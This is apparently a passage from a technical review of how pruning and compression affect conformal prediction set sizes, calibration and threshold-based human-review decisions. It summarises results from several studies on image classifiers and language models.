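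One of their methods removed the units with the smallest weights. Another, designed for the purpose, removed each unit in turn, recorded how the average set size changed, and then pruned the units whose removal changed it least or reduced it most. They retrained the pruned networks for 5 epochs, compared with 40 for the original training. The table gives the smallest average set size at any pruning ratio, with that ratio in brackets. The small network has hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, and the large one has 1,024, 1,024 and 512.

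| Data and network | Dense | Smallest weights removed | Units chosen by set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covtype, small | 1.39 | 1.43 (10%) | 1.41 (40%) |
| Covtype, large | 1.41 | 1.41 (50%) | 1.38 (70%) |
| MNIST, small | 1.18 | 1.20 (80%) | 1.19 (80%) |
| MNIST, large | 1.34 | 1.28 (80%) | 1.30 (80%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, small | 2.13 | 2.01 (80%) | 1.99 (60%) |
| Fashion-MNIST, large | 2.44 | 2.04 (80%) | 1.97 (80%) |

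The Fashion-MNIST results are the best sign that a benefit of pruning can remain after recalibration. Removing 80% of the large network's units shrank the average set by about 0.4 to 0.5 labels. On MNIST and Covtype, the differences are small, and the dense network sometimes does better. Without retraining, pruning generally made the sets larger or at best left them unchanged.

The gain may not come entirely from removing units. The pruned networks trained for five extra epochs that the dense networks didn't get. Picking the best of several pruning ratios after seeing the results also biases the comparison in their favor, which matters most where the differences are small. On MNIST, the small dense network (1.18) beat every pruned version of the large one, so it would have been better to train a smaller network from the start. On Fashion-MNIST, however, both pruned networks beat the small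 dense one.

Zhao and Bellotti acknowledge that their method of choosing units by set size uses the calibration examples to decide what to prune, so the coverage guarantee no longer strictly holds. The observed error rates still stayed close to the 1% target, and using a separate set of examples for pruning would restore the guarantee.

Alvarez (2024), in *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning*, puts the guarantee on the pruning ratio instead. The user sets a maximum error rate, and the procedure tests increasingly heavy pruning until it can no longer reject the hypothesis that the error is above the limit. For example, with 9,000 calibration images and a limit of 3%, a pruned network that makes 240 errors passes, because a network with a true error rate of 3% would make so few only about 3% of the time. For a small MNIST network, the procedure allowed 65% sparsity at a limit of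 3% and 78% at a limit of 5%, both with 95% certainty. These limits apply to accuracy, but the method accepts any loss between 0 and 1, so it could limit half the Brier score, which would protect the quality of the probabilities too.

### Pruning language models to keep the sets small

Shihab and colleagues pruned language models without retraining them, and their method, Calibration-Preserving Pruning (CPP), tries to protect the conformal scores directly. Setting a weight $\theta_j$ to zero changes it by $-\theta_j$, so the score $s$ changes by roughly $-\theta_j \, \partial s/\partial\theta_j$. CPP squares this and averages it over a labelled pruning sample:

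$$I_{\text{cal}}(\theta_j) = \theta_j^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

A weight of 0.2 with a typical gradient of 5 scores 1, while a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.0025. CPP would keep the first weight, whereas magnitude pruning would keep the second. In practice, CPP takes a weighted average of $I_{\text{cal}}$ and the importance score from an existing method such as Wanda or SparseGPT. It uses validation data to choose a weighting that makes the sets smaller without lowering validation accuracy by more than two points.

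Small changes in the scores should keep the sets small. If pruning moves every score by at most $\varepsilon$, the threshold $q$ also moves by at most $\varepsilon$, so a label can enter the pruned network's set only if its old score was no more than $2\varepsilon$ above the old threshold. The theorem doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$, and CPP limits it only approximately.

These are the results at 50% sparsity and about 90% coverage. The model sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories in DBpedia-14, and customer requests into 77 types in Banking77 and 150 in CLINC150.

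| Model and task | Accuracy: dense, pruned, with CPP | Average set size: dense, pruned, with CPP |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, DBpedia-14 | 0.963, 0.934, 0.946 | 1.43, 2.31, 1.88 |
| Llama-3-8B, DBpedia-14 | 0.78, 0.61, 0.65 | 4.5, 8.9, 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DBpedia-14 | not reported, 0.347, 0.366 | not reported, 10.1, 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | not reported, 0.327, 0.351 | not reported, 36.7, 32.1 |
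| Qwen2.5-1.5B, CLINC150 | not reported, 0.292, 0.326 | not reported, 68.9, 61.7 |

The base method is magnitude pruning for RoBERTa and SparseGPT for the others. CPP reduced the average set size in every row, and in 13 of 15 combinations of task and sparsity for Qwen. But the sets are still large. For example, an average of 8.6 categories out of 14 rules out fewer than half of them.

The two rows with dense results are the most relevant to recalibration. Both networks had a fresh threshold and reached the same coverage, yet SparseGPT nearly doubled the average size of Llama's prediction sets, and CPP reversed only about two fifths of the increase. Recalibrating the pruned model's outputs would probably not close this gap, because accuracy also fell by 17 points. Zhao and Bellotti's networks did much better at higher pruning ratios, probably because they were retrained and had far simpler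 tasks.

CPP's advantage over ordinary pruning may have little to do with calibration. Wanda doesn't use labels, whereas CPP does, so Shihab and colleagues compared it with other methods that use labelled gradients. These are the results for Qwen on DBpedia-14:

| Method | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.310 | 11.2 |
| SNIP-style gradient score | 0.341 | 9.6 |
| Wanda combined with the SNIP-style score | 0.352 | 9.2 |
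| Wanda combined with CPP | 0.297 | 9.0 |
| Wanda combined with threshold-aware CPP | 0.319 | 8.4 |

CPP saved 2.2 labels, while adding an ordinary SNIP-style gradient score to Wanda saved 2.0, with an accuracy more than five points higher. The 0.2 difference is within the margin of error. The similar savings are unsurprising because the conformal score of the true label is the same quantity as the training loss. The SNIP-style score averages the absolute value of weight times gradient, while CPP averages its square.

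The threshold-aware version differs more from ordinary gradient pruning because it also uses the gradients of wrong labels whose scores lie near the threshold, since those labels are the most likely to enter or leave a set. It gave the smallest sets in this comparison but took nearly nine times as long as Wanda. Combined with SparseGPT, it reduced the average set size to 7.8 labels and raised accuracy to 0.372.

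Shihab and colleagues withdrew some of their earlier results after an audit found entries in which the prediction sets contained every label but coverage was below 100%, which is impossible. The figures above come from the corrected experiments.

In *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026), Tong and colleagues applied conformal prediction to 12 language models on five tasks, under various forms of quantisation and pruning. They found that accuracy and uncertainty often did not change together under compression. A compressed model that keeps its accuracy may therefore still need larger prediction sets, which checking accuracy alone would miss.

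### Keeping the dense network's threshold

Tong and colleagues recalibrated each compressed model. Kim instead applied the dense network's threshold unchanged to the sparse network. That threshold had been set on validation data to send the dense network's least certain 10% of inputs to a human reviewer.

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 lottery tickets at 80% sparsity were 94.39% accurate, compared with 94.53% for the dense networks, but 8.5% of the accept-or-review decisions changed. Two networks that each independently sent a random 10% of inputs to review would disagree on 18% of inputs. If the dense network and the ticket both send 10% to review, a change of 8.5% means that about four in ten of the inputs a human used to check are now accepted automatically, and an equal number that used to be accepted now go to review.

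The predicted class changed on only 4.8% of inputs, so at least 3.6% kept their class and still got a different decision. Kim's theorem says that such changes have no upper limit. The proof builds a second classifier from the first:

1. Pick any group of inputs, making up whatever share of the total is wanted.
2. Reverse the dense network's decision for inputs in this group and keep it for all others.
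3. Give each input the same predicted class as before, with a confidence above the threshold if the new decision is to accept and below it if the decision is to review.
4. Divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

With ten classes and a threshold of 0.8, the confidence could drop from 0.9 to 0.5. If the other nine classes share the remaining 0.5 equally, each gets about 0.06, so the predicted class stays the same and only the decision based on the threshold changes.

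For any margin $\varepsilon$, pruning can change a decision only if the dense network's confidence was within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold or pruning moved the confidence by more than $\varepsilon$. If 6% of inputs lie within 0.02 of the threshold and pruning moves the confidence of 3% by more than 0.02, at most 9% of decisions can change. Small shifts in confidence can therefore change many decisions only when many inputs lie near the threshold.

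Average calibration error doesn't detect this. In another CIFAR-10 experiment by Kim, also at 80% sparsity, the tickets' average ECE was within 0.01 percentage points of the dense networks'.

None of this establishes that sparsity caused the changes. Two dense networks trained from different random starts would also disagree on some decisions, perhaps just as many. Kim's appendix does not compare such networks, and Kim says in its discussion of limitations that this comparison is needed to separate the effect of sparsity from that of ordinary retraining.

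The appendix does offer some indirect evidence. Kim ran two experiments at 80% sparsity, the second with a lower learning rate for fine-tuning:

| Sparse network | Starting weights | Decisions changed, first experiment | Decisions changed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket | Dense network's initial weights | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Same mask, new start | New random weights | 8.9% | not tested |
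| RigL | Random weights | not tested | 8.9% |
| Magnitude pruning in one step | Dense network's trained weights | 6.9% | 3.7% |

All these networks were within 0.4 points of the dense network's accuracy. Those retrained from the start changed 8% to 9% of decisions, regardless of which weights were removed. Those that kept the dense network's trained weights changed fewer, and with gentle fine-tuning they changed less than half as many. Lottery tickets changed 8.3% of decisions at 50% sparsity, almost the same as at 80%. This suggests that retraining accounts for much of the disagreement. But the pattern didn't hold for a pretrained ConvNeXt, where magnitude pruning changed 11.7% of decisions and lottery tickets changed 9.7%.

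Such changes are also common in compressed language models. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on the same questions. Singh found that the share of questions only one of the two models answered correctly was typically about five times the difference in their accuracy. In 145 comparisons the accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

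An organisation could adjust the threshold until the pruned network again sends 10% of inputs to review. This would restore the reviewers' workload but not the original selection of cases. Fine-tuning gently from the dense network's weights seems to preserve individual decisions better, at least for networks like Kim's ResNet-18. Counting changed decisions requires no labels, so anyone replacing a network can run both versions on recent inputs and inspect the cases where they disagree.
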